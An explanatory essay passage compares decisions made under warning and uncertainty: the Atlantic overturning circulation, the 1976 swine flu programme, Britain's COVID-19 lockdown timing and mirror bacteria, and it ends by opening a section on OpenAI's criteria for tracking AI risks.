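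Direct measurements avoid the problems of old temperature records, but they also take time. *Key drivers of large scale changes* cites an estimate that detecting a decline with 90% confidence requires 29 to 67 years of measurements. The series began in 2004, so that point would come between 2033 and 2071. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) reports up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

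Suppose governments need 25 years to bring greenhouse gas emissions to net zero. To finish by a threshold in 2065, they would have to start by 2040. The 95% range for the threshold runs from 2037 to 2109, which gives latest start dates from 2012 to 2084. So even if one accepts the 2023 prediction in full, the latest start date may have passed before the prediction, or it may be almost 60 years away.

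Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock asked in *Turning Back from the Brink* (2009) whether managers who react to a warning sign can still prevent the shift it signals. They used a model of a lake where large sport fish keep smaller fish in check. If the large fish become too scarce, the small fish multiply and eat the large fish's young, which keeps the lake in its new state.

Either angling or building along the shore could tip the modelled lake. Managers can cut angling almost at once, so they could sometimes wait until the shift had begun and still reverse it. Building along the shore removes the fallen trees where fish shelter, and these take decades to replace, so managers had to act well before the shift. The warning signs rose strongly only once the shift was under way, which was often too late.

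Biggs and colleagues concluded that researchers should work out in advance what level of a warning sign is dangerous, instead of waiting to detect a clear increase. They also recommended making policy quicker to respond. Greenhouse gas levels, like shoreline development and unlike angling, can be reduced only slowly, because power stations, vehicles and buildings last for decades and much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. The lake model leaves out much of what matters in an ocean, but its main result requires only a tipping point, a late warning and a cause that is slow to remove.

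### Crossing the threshold and coming back

Passing a threshold does not always make the shift inevitable. When the left valley disappears, the ball still needs time to roll away, and if the valley returns soon enough the ball can settle back into it. Paul Ritchie and colleagues explored this in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate* (2021), with simple models in which global warming peaks and then falls back to 1.5°C. They found that slow systems such as the AMOC can exceed their threshold for a time without tipping. Near the threshold, an overshoot is safe if

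peak excess × (time above the threshold)² < a constant

where the constant depends on how quickly the system responds. An overshoot that lasts twice as long can be only a quarter as large.

Applying this rule to the model that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted gives a safe overshoot of about ten years. This assumes that the pressure crosses the threshold at its estimated pace and curves smoothly back, and that no random disturbance intervenes. But the fitted model responds to disturbances within a few months, and Ben-Yami and colleagues point out that in climate models the AMOC varies most strongly over periods of 5 to 100 years. If the AMOC responded ten times more slowly than the fitted model but still took 133 years to reach the threshold, the safe overshoot would be about 45 years.

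An overshoot of 45 years might give a late response time to work, but only if warming falls back below the threshold. Net-zero emissions would roughly stop further warming but not reverse it, so getting back below the threshold would probably also require removing carbon dioxide from the air. A plan that relies on an overshoot therefore depends on technology that nobody has yet used at the scale needed.

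The speed of warming may matter too. Utrecht University research described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) suggests that the AMOC has no fixed temperature at which it collapses, and that it might survive slow warming but not fast warming. If so, slower emissions growth would reduce the danger even if the world eventually reached the same temperature, and no single temperature limit would reliably mark the point of no return.

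### What governments have done

In October 2024, 44 climate scientists wrote to the Nordic Council of Ministers that governments had greatly underestimated the risk. Iceland responded most strongly to such warnings. Its climate minister, Jóhann Páll Jóhannsson, told Reuters in November 2025 that the government had classed a possible collapse as a national security concern, which lets ministries plan for the worst case. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding an £81 million programme to develop early warnings of tipping points.

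The Finnish oceanographer Aleksi Nummelin and his colleagues recommended in 2026 that the Nordic countries lead in creating a monitoring and warning system. KU's *Atlantin merivirrat heikkenevät oletettua voimakkaammin* reports that they also want governments to tighten emissions targets as the risk of collapse grows, and to include the risk in national supply plans and in the work of the EU and NATO. But if specialists cannot agree on whether the circulation has weakened since 1850, governments might not tighten targets tied to the measured risk until after the latest start date.

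Cutting emissions does not have to wait for that agreement. Nummelin told KU in 2024 that there are many other pressing reasons to act on climate change, so most of the money spent on cuts would not be wasted if the AMOC proved stable. The argument that spending on protection cannot be recovered is stronger for adaptation. Europe is preparing for hotter summers and milder winters, while a collapse would require much of it to prepare for severe cold. Better insulation and larger food reserves would help in either case, but a northern country that rebuilt its farming and heating for a colder climate could lose most of that investment if the collapse never came.

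## Swine flu in 1976 and COVID-19 in 2020: acting too soon and acting too late

The Atlantic circulation would probably take decades to get from a first warning sign to a point of no return. An epidemic may take only weeks, because infections keep doubling. Suppose infections double every 3 days and deaths come about 21 days after infection. By the time the first deaths provide proof, infections have doubled seven times, a factor of 2⁷ = 128. If the disease kills 1% of those infected, the first death suggests that about 100 people had been infected three weeks earlier and about 12,800 have been infected by now. Even if transmission stopped that day, about 128 people would die.

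Over t days, infections grow by a factor of 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Growth in 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5 times | 128 times |
| 4 days | 3.4 times | 38 times |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 11 times |

A week's delay therefore means about five times as many infections at the fastest of these rates and about twice as many at the slowest. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that infections in mid-March 2020 were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. At those rates, a week's delay multiplied infections by 3.2 to 3.7.

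Delay can also prolong restrictions. Suppose infections double every 4 days without restrictions and halve every 14 days with them. If a government waits a week to spare people the restrictions, infections go through 1.75 more doublings, and reversing that growth takes an extra 24.5 days of restrictions.

It is sometimes best to hold a measure in reserve while learning more about a disease. But when an epidemic grows as fast as COVID-19 did early on, there is effectively no time to do this until strong measures have slowed it, according to *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control*. Both points assume that the disease is spreading, whereas in 1976 American officials acted against a swine flu pandemic that did not occur.

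### What officials knew after Fort Dix

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey began falling ill with influenza. One refused to go into hospital, joined an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified the virus in four of the cases, including his, as swine flu. Experts believed a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Few people under 50 were likely to have antibodies against swine flu.

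Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstruct what happened next from files and interviews. By early March, investigators had found 13 sick recruits, and blood samples suggested that as many as 500 had caught the virus. The outbreak was a real warning sign, but nobody could find the virus spreading between people anywhere in the world outside the one army camp, which was a reason to doubt that a pandemic would follow.

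CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody mentioned a figure at the meeting. Few expected a virus as deadly as the one in 1918. An adviser who thought a pandemic had a 2% chance of happening, and a 2% chance of being that deadly if it happened, would have put the chance of another 1918 at 1 in 2,500.

These long odds dropped out of the advice as it moved up through the government. David Sencer, CDC's director, wrote of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and cited the death toll of 1918. Two days later David Mathews, the health secretary, told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts, none of whom objected, and announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country.

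Some preparation was easy to justify. Suppose a pandemic had a 2% chance of happening and would have killed 50,000 people without the vaccine or 25,000 with it. The programme would then have saved 500 lives on average, at $270,000 each.

### One decision where there should have been two

Drug companies grow influenza vaccine in hens' eggs. In March 1976 they had just used their egg supply for the next winter's ordinary vaccine, and Sencer gave the government two weeks to decide on a new one if they were to make it in time. The government therefore had to decide soon whether to manufacture the vaccine, but it could decide later whether to inject people, because no vaccine would be ready for months. Sencer's memorandum instead presented manufacture, planning and mass vaccination as a single "go or no go" choice.

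Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism is that the government should have separated making the vaccine from giving it. It could have ordered the vaccine in March and begun vaccinating only after a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Russell Alexander, one of the advisers, had asked on 10 March what evidence would make them stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

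CDC staff had a serious objection to stockpiling. Vaccination takes two weeks to produce immunity, and in that time air travellers could carry the virus across the country. If 100 people had the virus and infections doubled every 3 days, there would be about 100,000 infections after a month and, if nothing slowed the spread, 100 million after two. Leading sceptics of the programme told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and completed vaccination within two months of the virus reappearing. That would have been too late for many people in such a fast epidemic. Neustadt and Fineberg believe a more conditional plan would have served the country well even in a second outbreak, but this seems too confident if the outbreak had begun in winter.

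But this objection matters only once there is vaccine to give. Nobody in the programme received an injection before 1 October, so the government could have waited until September to decide without delaying anyone's protection. By then it would have had six more months of evidence. It could also have spent those months preparing clinics and settling who would give the injections, which would have shortened the response time.

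Separating the decisions would not have saved much money. Sencer put the total cost at $134 million, of which $100 million was for vaccine that the government would have bought anyway. The benefit would have been fewer side effects and less damage to CDC's reputation.

Another official had warned Sencer that it would look bad if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Officials may expect more blame for withholding a vaccine than for giving it unnecessarily, though in this case they were heavily blamed for giving it.

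The decision was hard to revise because nobody had stated a probability. In July Ford asked Theodore Cooper, the senior health official under Mathews, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, although most specialists sensed that the odds were falling every week. Suppose the chance of a pandemic had been 10% in March, and that if one was coming, there was a one-in-five chance of seeing no further cases by July. The absence of cases would then have lowered the probability to about 2%. Ford, who had been given no estimate to update, decided to continue.

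### Forty million vaccinations and no pandemic

Vaccinations started late, partly because insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. Congress passed a law in August to address their liability, after an unrelated outbreak of what became known as Legionnaires' disease caused alarm. Between 1 October and 16 December more than 40 million people received the vaccine, twice as many as in any previous influenza season.

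On 11 October, three people over 70 with heart disease died soon after being vaccinated at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine. CDC explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 die each day, so if a million people of that age were vaccinated, 100 to 120 would die within a day by coincidence. CDC would have done better to publish this figure before the scare.

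In November a Minnesota doctor reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, and more reports followed. On 16 December Sencer recommended halting the vaccinations, and Ford agreed the same day. Only one person that autumn had caught swine flu without a direct link to pigs. By January, officials estimated that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times as likely, with about one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every 2 million. For 40 million people, that is about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

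Sencer's memorandum put the 1918 death toll at more than 400 for every 100,000 Americans, or about 1 in 250. Counting only deaths, and assuming the vaccine gave full protection, a 1-in-2-million risk of dying from it would have been worth taking if the chance of an equally deadly pandemic was above 1 in 8,000. So even if the advisers had known about the side effect in March, it alone would not have made vaccination a bad choice. By December there was still no epidemic, so vaccination offered almost no benefit to justify the same small risk.

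Halting the programme also carried a risk. The vaccine for high-risk people combined protection against swine flu and Victoria flu, an ordinary strain, so the suspension withheld both. When Victoria flu broke out in a Miami nursing home in late January 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, released the combined vaccine for high-risk groups.

### Britain in February and March 2020

Britain made the opposite mistake with COVID-19 by acting too late. The disease contributed to more than 235,000 deaths there by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). In November 2025, Heather Hallett, the former judge who chairs the public inquiry, published her findings on the main political decisions. In *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, she calls the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too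 late" and February 2020 "a lost month".

By the start of February, the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency and Britain had confirmed its first two cases. Hallett says the warning signs were clear once scientists knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing many more serious cases there than officials reported. All four governments knew that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of the population would catch it.

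In the second week of February, Ferguson's group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die, about 1%. The government's modelling committee did not include such an estimate in its consensus statement until after 1 March. Ferguson told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the committee had caused delays by insisting on comparable results from several independent groups. This requirement is a sensible protection against error, but infections that double every 4 days will double almost five times during a 19-day delay.

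Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports that government work slowed during the school holiday in the third week of February, and that the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired none of that month's meetings of Cobra, the emergency committee. At the end of that week, Italy found a large outbreak and closed off several towns. Ministers discussed the virus only under "any other business" until 24 February in Northern Ireland and 25 February in Scotland, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

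Johnson chaired his first Cobra meeting on the virus on 2 March, and officials announced the first death in Britain on 5 March. Scientists' warnings became more urgent the following week. Channel 4 News revealed in *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) that a paper dated 9 March by Steven Riley, also at Imperial, urged the government to replace its policy of slowing the epidemic with intense control measures such as a lockdown. A lawyer told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that on 10 March Ferguson emailed a Downing Street adviser a paper on the timing of restrictions that he was extremely keen for Johnson to see. On 12 March the government asked people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days.

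On 16 March the British government asked everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. The same day, Ferguson's group projected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain if the government only slowed the epidemic. The government's scientific advisers still thought cases were doubling every 5 to 6 days, a rate at which a week's delay would multiply infections by 2.2 to 2.6. The epidemic was growing faster than that, so delay was more dangerous than it seemed. Schools and pubs closed on 20 March, and Johnson announced a lockdown on 23 March.

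Hallett concludes that by then the governments had no choice, but only because they had acted too slowly. If they had introduced the measures of 16 March earlier, the lockdown might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, and there would have been time to see whether the milder measures worked. Hospital admissions can take up to two weeks to reflect a change in infections. With a doubling time of 4 days, infections could grow elevenfold in that time if the measures failed. A government can therefore wait for the results only while cases are few and hospitals have room for such a rise.

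By the autumn, governments had better data and ample warning of a second wave, so uncertainty cannot explain their failure to act in time. Hallett calls that failure "inexcusable". She suggests that a short lockdown in late September or early October might have made England's November lockdown shorter and less severe, or even unnecessary. Scotland avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn by acting quickly against local outbreaks.

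### Where the estimate of 23,000 deaths comes from

Hallett says a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, attributes the figure to Ferguson's team. Edward Knock and others at Imperial published a similar calculation in 2021. Their model follows people in each English region, including care home residents, from infection to recovery or death. They adjusted the rate of transmission over time until the model matched records such as hospital admissions and deaths, then simulated a lockdown one week earlier.

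In the model, an earlier lockdown reduced estimated deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model is right, the earlier lockdown could have saved as few as about 10,000 lives or as many as 33,000.

If infections grew 3.4 times during the last week before lockdown, simple doubling would suggest that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by about 70%. The model's figure is probably lower because people were already seeing less of each other after 16 March, which slowed the spread.

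Johnston quotes two critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who say the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. Their criticism of the presentation is reasonable, because Hallett's statement gives a single number without a range. The head of the Office for Statistics Regulation also wrote to the Inquiry in February 2026 about how it had presented the modelling, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*.

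UnHerd (2025) objects that the Inquiry refused to consider peer-reviewed research on how lockdowns affected deaths. One reason to doubt the effect of lockdowns is that people also change their behaviour without orders. The statistician Simon Wood worked back from death records and estimated that fatal infections were already falling before lockdown began on 23 March. If so, the lockdown itself achieved less than the model assumes. But reducing contact earlier would still have saved lives, whether or not the law required it. Wood's result also supports Hallett's suggestion that milder measures might have been enough.

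*Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders* found that the timing of orders had only a modest effect on when cases and deaths peaked, though the effect was stronger in regions that acted late. But the date of the peak is a poor guide to how many people died.

Models of other countries also show large effects from short delays. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, cites estimates that China would have had 40,991 cases by the end of April if measures had started five days earlier, and 351,874 if they had started five days later. In May 2020, Sen Pei, Sasikiran Kandula and Jeffrey Shaman used a model of spread within and between US counties to estimate that the same measures a week earlier would have prevented about 36,000 deaths by 3 May, or 55% of those reported.

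The English and American estimates are similar partly because both assume that people would have changed their behaviour just as much a week earlier. But people might have been less willing to comply when they had seen fewer deaths. British officials had announced 55 deaths by 16 March and 335 by 23 March. The English estimate also counts deaths only up to 1 July, and some of the people saved in spring might have caught the virus and died the next winter. The figure of 23,000 is therefore much less certain than the conclusion that delay caused deaths.

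### The cost of each mistake

The American programme led to perhaps 20 deaths and several hundred cases of paralysis. If the English estimate is right, delaying the lockdown by a week led to about a thousand times as many deaths. Doctors could identify patients who had become ill after vaccination in 1976, but no one can say which of the people who died in England would have survived if the lockdown had come earlier. Hallett says vulnerable or disadvantaged people were the most likely to die and also suffered most from the restrictions.

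Ford could stop the vaccinations in a day, about a month after the Minnesota report, but nobody could undo the injections already given. Britain could not undo a week's delay in locking down. Deaths kept rising for about two weeks after the lockdown began, because the people dying had caught the virus earlier.

This does not mean that governments should impose a lockdown at the first warning sign, since an unnecessary lockdown does far more harm than an unnecessary vaccine. A lawyer for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry said that the UK economy shrank by 10% in 2020, and that lockdowns harmed education and mental health and left other illnesses untreated (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 3 October 2023*, 2023). The virus would have caused some of this harm even without lockdowns. Still, by the rule p × a × D > C, a lockdown requires much stronger evidence than an order for eggs to make vaccine.

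Preparing before deciding on the final step would have helped in 2020 too. In February ministers could have expanded testing and planned how to impose restrictions, lift them and protect children from their effects. Most of this would not have wasted much money if the virus had disappeared, as swine flu did. Hallett found that none of the four governments had prepared adequately for a lockdown.

False alarms can also make people less willing to believe later warnings. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, but had now lost its innocence. When the government proposed a much smaller influenza programme in 1978, some members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came "from the same folks who brought us swine flu". But Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the wider public was small, and possibly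 positive because millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time.

In 2009 a different swine flu virus did cause a pandemic. Gerwin (2012), in *The Challenge of Providing the Public with Actionable Information during a Pandemic*, found that public views of the vaccine's safety still differed from the government's message, although officials had studied the lessons of 1976 carefully. Two Canadian doctors, Richard Schabas and Neil Rau, blamed the alarm that year on WHO's rigid pandemic plans, according to Inside Story. They said WHO had removed severe disease from its definition of a pandemic shortly before the virus appeared. A definition based only on spread will produce more false alarms, but if officials wait to learn how severe a disease is, they lose weeks in which infections are doubling.

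It is hard to show that either episode slowed the response to COVID-19. Hallett attributes Britain's slow start partly to misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic, and she does not mention earlier false alarms in her statement.

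## Mirror bacteria: a harm that might give no usable warning after release

In 1976 and 2020, officials could study a virus and count patients. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the evidence about its dangers comes from biological theory and experiments on single molecules. Several scientists who once hoped to build one now want governments to prevent anyone from doing so.

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Life almost always uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would be a cell made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution could not produce one, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

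Handedness matters because molecules have to fit together to act on each other. Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares them to hands and gloves in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Individual mirror molecules already exist, and some make good drugs because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. Unlike these molecules, a mirror bacterium could reproduce.

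The main warning came in December 2024, when 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in the journal Science (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might largely fail to recognise mirror bacteria. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production. Mirror versions of bacteria that the immune system normally clears could then multiply unchecked. In soil and water, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to eat them. The scientists say they cannot rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

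### Why the last chance to act may come before the first cell

Warning time after a release could be close to zero. According to the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), the notes of a British expert meeting, current monitoring for biological threats would miss mirror life because it detects only molecules with natural handedness. The first sign might be unexplained infections in people or wildlife, and by then the bacteria could have spread widely.

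Doctors might still save some patients, because a few existing antibiotics work regardless of handedness, but nobody can treat a whole ecosystem with antibiotics. The technical report published with the Science article says even countermeasures designed for use in the wild would have "little realistic prospect" of averting large and irreversible harms, as Micah Hanks reported in The Debrief.

Keeping the bacteria in a laboratory would not solve the problem. High-containment laboratories have accidents, and safeguards built into the cells could fail through evolution or human error. Once one group had made mirror bacteria, others could repeat the work without the safeguards. Adamala and colleagues therefore want to prevent the creation of any mirror organism, even one that seems well contained, in effect treating creation instead of release as the point of no return.

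Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years of the warning, or between about 2034 and 2054. Participants in the British meeting thought this was probably at least decades away. International agreements are slow enough that a treaty could come after the early date. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after Molina and Rowland's article on CFCs. A treaty on mirror life that took as long would be ready for signature in late 2037, three years too late if someone could build the bacteria by 2034.

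The latest start date may be earlier still, because each advance in the enabling research makes the remaining work cheaper and easier. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* warns that this would widen the range of people who might attempt to create mirror bacteria. Rules that took effect only when a single step remained would have to stop many more people, with much less time to find them. This is why the 38 scientists want action before the enabling research is complete. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States pursue slow measures such as laws and treaties in parallel, and treat countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

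Related research is moving quickly. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell that could copy its own genome, grow and divide for a few generations. The cell has ordinary handedness and does not count as alive, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary in The Straits Times by hosts of a scientific meeting on the subject. The commentary also cites an essay in which Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that AI more powerful than any available today could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

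### The waiting model when recall is almost impossible

In the waiting model, delay is better when q × p × (1 − w) × L > b. For mirror bacteria, w, the chance of a harmless withdrawal after release, is near zero, so the condition is roughly

q × p × L > b

Here p is the probability that creating mirror bacteria would lead to the catastrophe, L is the loss if it did, q is the chance that research during the delay would reveal whether they are dangerous, and b is what the world loses by getting them later.

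The loss from delay is probably small. The main proposed use for mirror bacteria is making mirror molecules in bulk, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) suggests that advances in chemical synthesis could meet therapeutic needs without the bacteria. The British notes express less confidence in this, because chemists cannot yet make some promising molecules at scale.

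Suppose delay costs $10 billion, and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, with each death valued at $10 million. L is then $1,000 trillion, and delay is worthwhile if q × p is more than 1 in 100,000. If research had a one-in-ten chance of settling the question, p would need to exceed only 1 in 10,000. A 50% chance of recalling the bacteria harmlessly would only double that threshold, to 1 in 5,000.

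All these figures are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate p, q or L. Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38, said there was not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity*. The low value of w is easier to defend, mainly because an infection would be hard to find and treat across whole ecosystems. Still, the possible loss is so much larger than the cost of delay that the conclusion would hold even if the guesses were far off. A critic who wanted to reject even a delay would have to show that p is tiny, or that research could teach us almost nothing.

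The second possibility is serious. According to the British notes, people will not understand many of the risks unless mirror life is created. If q were zero, the choice would be between creating mirror bacteria and never creating them. Suppose they would be worth $1 trillion in total if they proved safe. With the same L and no chance of recall, a permanent ban would be better if p were above about 1 in 1,000. A permanent ban therefore needs a stronger case than a delay, and with these numbers the case must be ten times stronger.

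Forgoing mirror bacteria carries fewer hidden dangers than forgoing a medicine, because nobody proposes them as protection against another catastrophe. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts raised the alarm and which gave their owners a strategic advantage. No industry depends on mirror bacteria yet, so they are still at the early stage of Collingridge's dilemma, when a technology is easy to control but its harms are usually hard to foresee. In this case, people already have a specific idea of what might go wrong.

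### How much can indirect evidence show?

Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the 299-page technical report. Nobody knows how a mirror organism would spread or how deadly it would be. Some scientists consider the danger too theoretical to justify bans.

There are also biological reasons for doubt. The mismatch that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also stop it from harming its host, since many bacteria cause disease through molecules that must fit the host's own. The participants in the British meeting said nobody knows how these two effects would balance. A mirror bacterium would also find fewer nutrients it could use. In a letter responding to the Science article, Ratmir Derda and colleagues argued that the assessment should give more attention to glycans, the sugar chains on cell surfaces,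 because immune systems might recognise some of their mirror forms.

Adamala and colleagues reply that a mirror bacterium would need no special means of attack if the immune system failed to stop it from growing. The British notes also say that even slight growth inside the body could be harmful. This answers the objection about disease-causing molecules better than the one about nutrients, because a bacterium that cannot grow in a host or in the wild cannot cause a catastrophe. Adamala and colleagues say that many environments contain enough usable nutrients, but the evidence that a living mirror cell could grow on them is only indirect.

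Most of the 38 scientists were sceptical of the risk at first. They say they would change their minds again if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers, and they invite arguments they have not considered. Their article does not name an experiment that would settle the question. Presumably the evidence would have to show that immune systems can cope with mirror bacteria or that the bacteria could not sustain themselves outside a laboratory.

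They recommend open, international research on how mirror molecules interact with the immune system, which would not require anyone to build a cell. This research could make the danger look more or less likely, but it would confirm a danger more easily than rule one out. A strong response in human immune cells would be good news for people but little evidence about the risk to wheat or frogs. The demand for compelling evidence of safety is therefore hard to meet, and a temporary ban could easily become permanent.

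Others question the funding behind the warnings. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), a report from a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation, points out that mainstream public funders supported the early research, while much of the money behind the recent warnings comes from philanthropies and networks concerned with existential risk. This is a reason to seek independent reviews and involve more countries, but the source of the money doesn't affect whether immune systems recognise mirror bacteria. Some of the scientists who signed the warning gave up a long-term goal of their own by doing so, which makes it harder to dismiss them as self-interested.

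### Does a warning spread the idea?

Publicising the dangers of mirror bacteria might give the idea to someone who wants to do harm. *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay from December 2024, argues, however, that people can avoid the threat only if they have common knowledge of it. Funders cannot refuse to support research whose dangers they have never heard of, and scientists working in good faith might have created mirror bacteria without realising the risk. The idea was also already public, since Wired had published an article on the dangers of mirror cells in 2010.

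The reply is strongest now, while making mirror bacteria would still require large investments and major technical advances, because a malicious reader can do little with the idea but a funder can act on it. But nobody can withdraw the publicity later, when the technology may be easier to use. It therefore makes sense to discuss the danger openly while being more careful about technical details. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments lead the communication and prepare for misunderstandings, instead of leaving the subject to whoever describes it most dramatically.

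### Which research to stop

Almost everyone in the debate distinguishes mirror organisms from mirror molecules. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, according to The Straits Times, and a ban on everything called "mirror life" could stop similar drugs from reaching patients. The dispute is about research that falls between making mirror molecules and making mirror organisms.

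| Line of research | Proposal by Adamala and colleagues | Other views |
|---|---|---|
| Work intended to create a mirror organism | Do not permit or fund it | Some scientists say bans are premature |
| A complete mirror genome or set of mirror proteins | Prevent its production | The British notes suggest limits on the size of mirror DNA, but warn that these could affect research on data storage |
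| A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins | Not named separately in their recommendations | Some scientists consider it a red line |
| Individual mirror molecules for drugs and research | No new restrictions | Broad agreement that it should continue |
| Synthetic cells of ordinary handedness | Most of this work should continue | It also provides knowledge that a mirror cell would require |

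A mirror ribosome is the hardest case because it could be useful for making mirror proteins but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Scientists behind the warning say, in slides posted by the US National Academies, that nobody should fund or conduct work to establish "key enabling technologies". Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, has instead proposed guidelines for synthetic biological entities regardless of their handedness. The hosts of the Singapore meeting would increase scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism.

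An early limit on research gives up more useful work but leaves more time to respond when someone breaks it. A limit just before the final step protects nearly all the useful work, but regulators would have to detect and stop a violation very quickly. Increasing scrutiny in stages is a sensible compromise if the stages are specific enough for a laboratory to know when it has reached one, but nobody has agreed on them yet.

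### The response in 2025 and 2026

Scientists discussed the warning in February 2025 at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, and 96 biotechnology experts signed a statement agreeing with the warning's conclusions. According to slides posted by the National Academies, a report on the conference found that no one there argued that the potential benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks. Meetings followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September, and the National Academies held a workshop on mirror-image biology at the end of September. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund research aimed at creating mirror organisms.

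Official bodies mostly reached similar conclusions. Participants in the British meeting wanted to prevent replicating mirror organisms, but warned that stopping all mirror research would weaken Britain's ability to manage the risks. Germany's biological safety commission called for a broad scientific and public debate. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further, recommending a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror organisms. In March 2026, the UN board called the risk from self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines.

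The United States took the firmest step with a policy dated 28 July 2026 (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", a category of work that could make biological agents more harmful and that includes creating mirror organisms (U.S. Government, 2026). The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy is not a general ban on privately funded work and that such a ban would require further legislation.

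No binding global ban exists either. At the Geneva event, someone asked how other countries could hold to account the few that are able to do this research. Two panellists pointed to the Montreal Protocol, whose broad benefits helped to keep countries in it. But that treaty could still work despite some cheating, because a factory that kept making CFCs added only a little to the damage and atmospheric measurements could reveal it. A mirror-life treaty might fail completely if one laboratory broke it, so inspectors would need to find the work before it succeeded.

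## How AI developers choose which risks to prepare for before any harm occurs

The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria assessed one specific danger, but a company that trains AI models has to choose among many possible dangers, most of which depend on abilities its models do not yet have. It cannot prepare equally for all of them, so several large developers have published criteria for deciding which ones need special precautions.

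OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its criteria in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an AI capability most closely if it creates a risk that meets five conditions:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
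- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could do the same harm, on the same scale and at the same cost, with the tools that existed before advanced AI, such as those of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the severe harm immediately, or they cannot escape it because no feasible remedy exists.

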